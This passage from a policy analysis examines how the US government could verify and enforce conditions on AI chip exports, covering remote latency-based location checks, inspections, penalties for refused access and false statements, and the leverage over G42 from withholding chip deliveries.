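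The critics are probably right that if a government can afford only one kind of check, it should find out who uses the chips and whether they are still there. But it can do part of that work remotely, which leaves inspectors more time to search the building for hardware they can find only in person, such as a hidden Huawei switch. In one method from Avellar and Grunewald's study, a server at a known location sends a message to a chip and times the signed reply. A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 200 kilometers away by optical fiber, though a skilled smuggler might still fool the system. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

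### Penalties and leverage

The conditions should specify in advance the penalty for refusing access. When an inspector can't complete a visit, BIS can rate it "unverified" and add the company to a watch list, but the inspector general found that staff had not listed the Chinese companies involved in 13 unsatisfactory checks. Baker and colleagues note that governments can presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. For chips, a simple rule would be to withhold the next batch until inspectors have searched any room they were kept out of. That would matter much more to an operator than a fine like the $14,000 proposed for Stealth Communications.

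False statements need a separate penalty. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) notes that companies write their own end-use certificates and letters of assurance, and that a company intent on evasion won't admit it in these documents. The maximum civil penalty for an export violation is about $374,000, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026), which is less than the price of eight chips. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, has complained that companies often treat its penalties as "a mere cost of doing business" and has asked Congress to raise them.

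US law also allows a fine of twice the transaction's value if that is higher. If a false removal claim led to the shipment of one batch in the example, worth $180 million, BIS could argue for a penalty of up to $360 million. The agency might have trouble collecting that from a company with few assets in the United States.

Missing records are often easier to prove than hidden equipment. Torres Trade Law describes a 2026 case involving the technology group Teledyne in which BIS alleged that a company had failed to keep records its license required, including the serial numbers of products it had demonstrated in China. A removal condition could require the operator to keep delivery logs and destruction records. BIS could then act on missing logs without first finding a Huawei switch or other prohibited hardware.

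The strongest penalty is to withhold chips, and it weakens with every delivery. After the first batch in the example, the operator still has $540 million worth of chips to lose. If an inspection has a 50 percent chance of catching the operator with banned equipment, the expected loss from cheating is $270 million worth of chips. Once the last batch arrives, the expected loss falls to zero unless the operator wants more chips. The government could hold back part of the last batch until the site has passed a full year of checks, but it can't withhold those chips forever.

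Taking chips back, or even stopping their use, is much harder than withholding them. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) reports that when the Commerce Department clarified in May 2026 that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a license, it let companies keep using the chips they had already bought. The government can still threaten to block future generations of chips, spare parts and technical support, which works best against an operator that plans to keep expanding.

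The July 2026 exemption reduced US leverage over G42. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that it is unclear what the United States got in return. The United States will have another chance to ask for evidence of removal when the exemption expires in April 2027. In September, Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026) reported that G42 was in early talks about bringing in an American majority owner or setting up a new US entity, but had not made a final decision. American ownership would make it easier for US authorities to demand records and punish false statements. But if it also gave G42 permanent access to chips, the US government would lose its best way to get inspectors into the older halls, so it should settle the inspection terms first.
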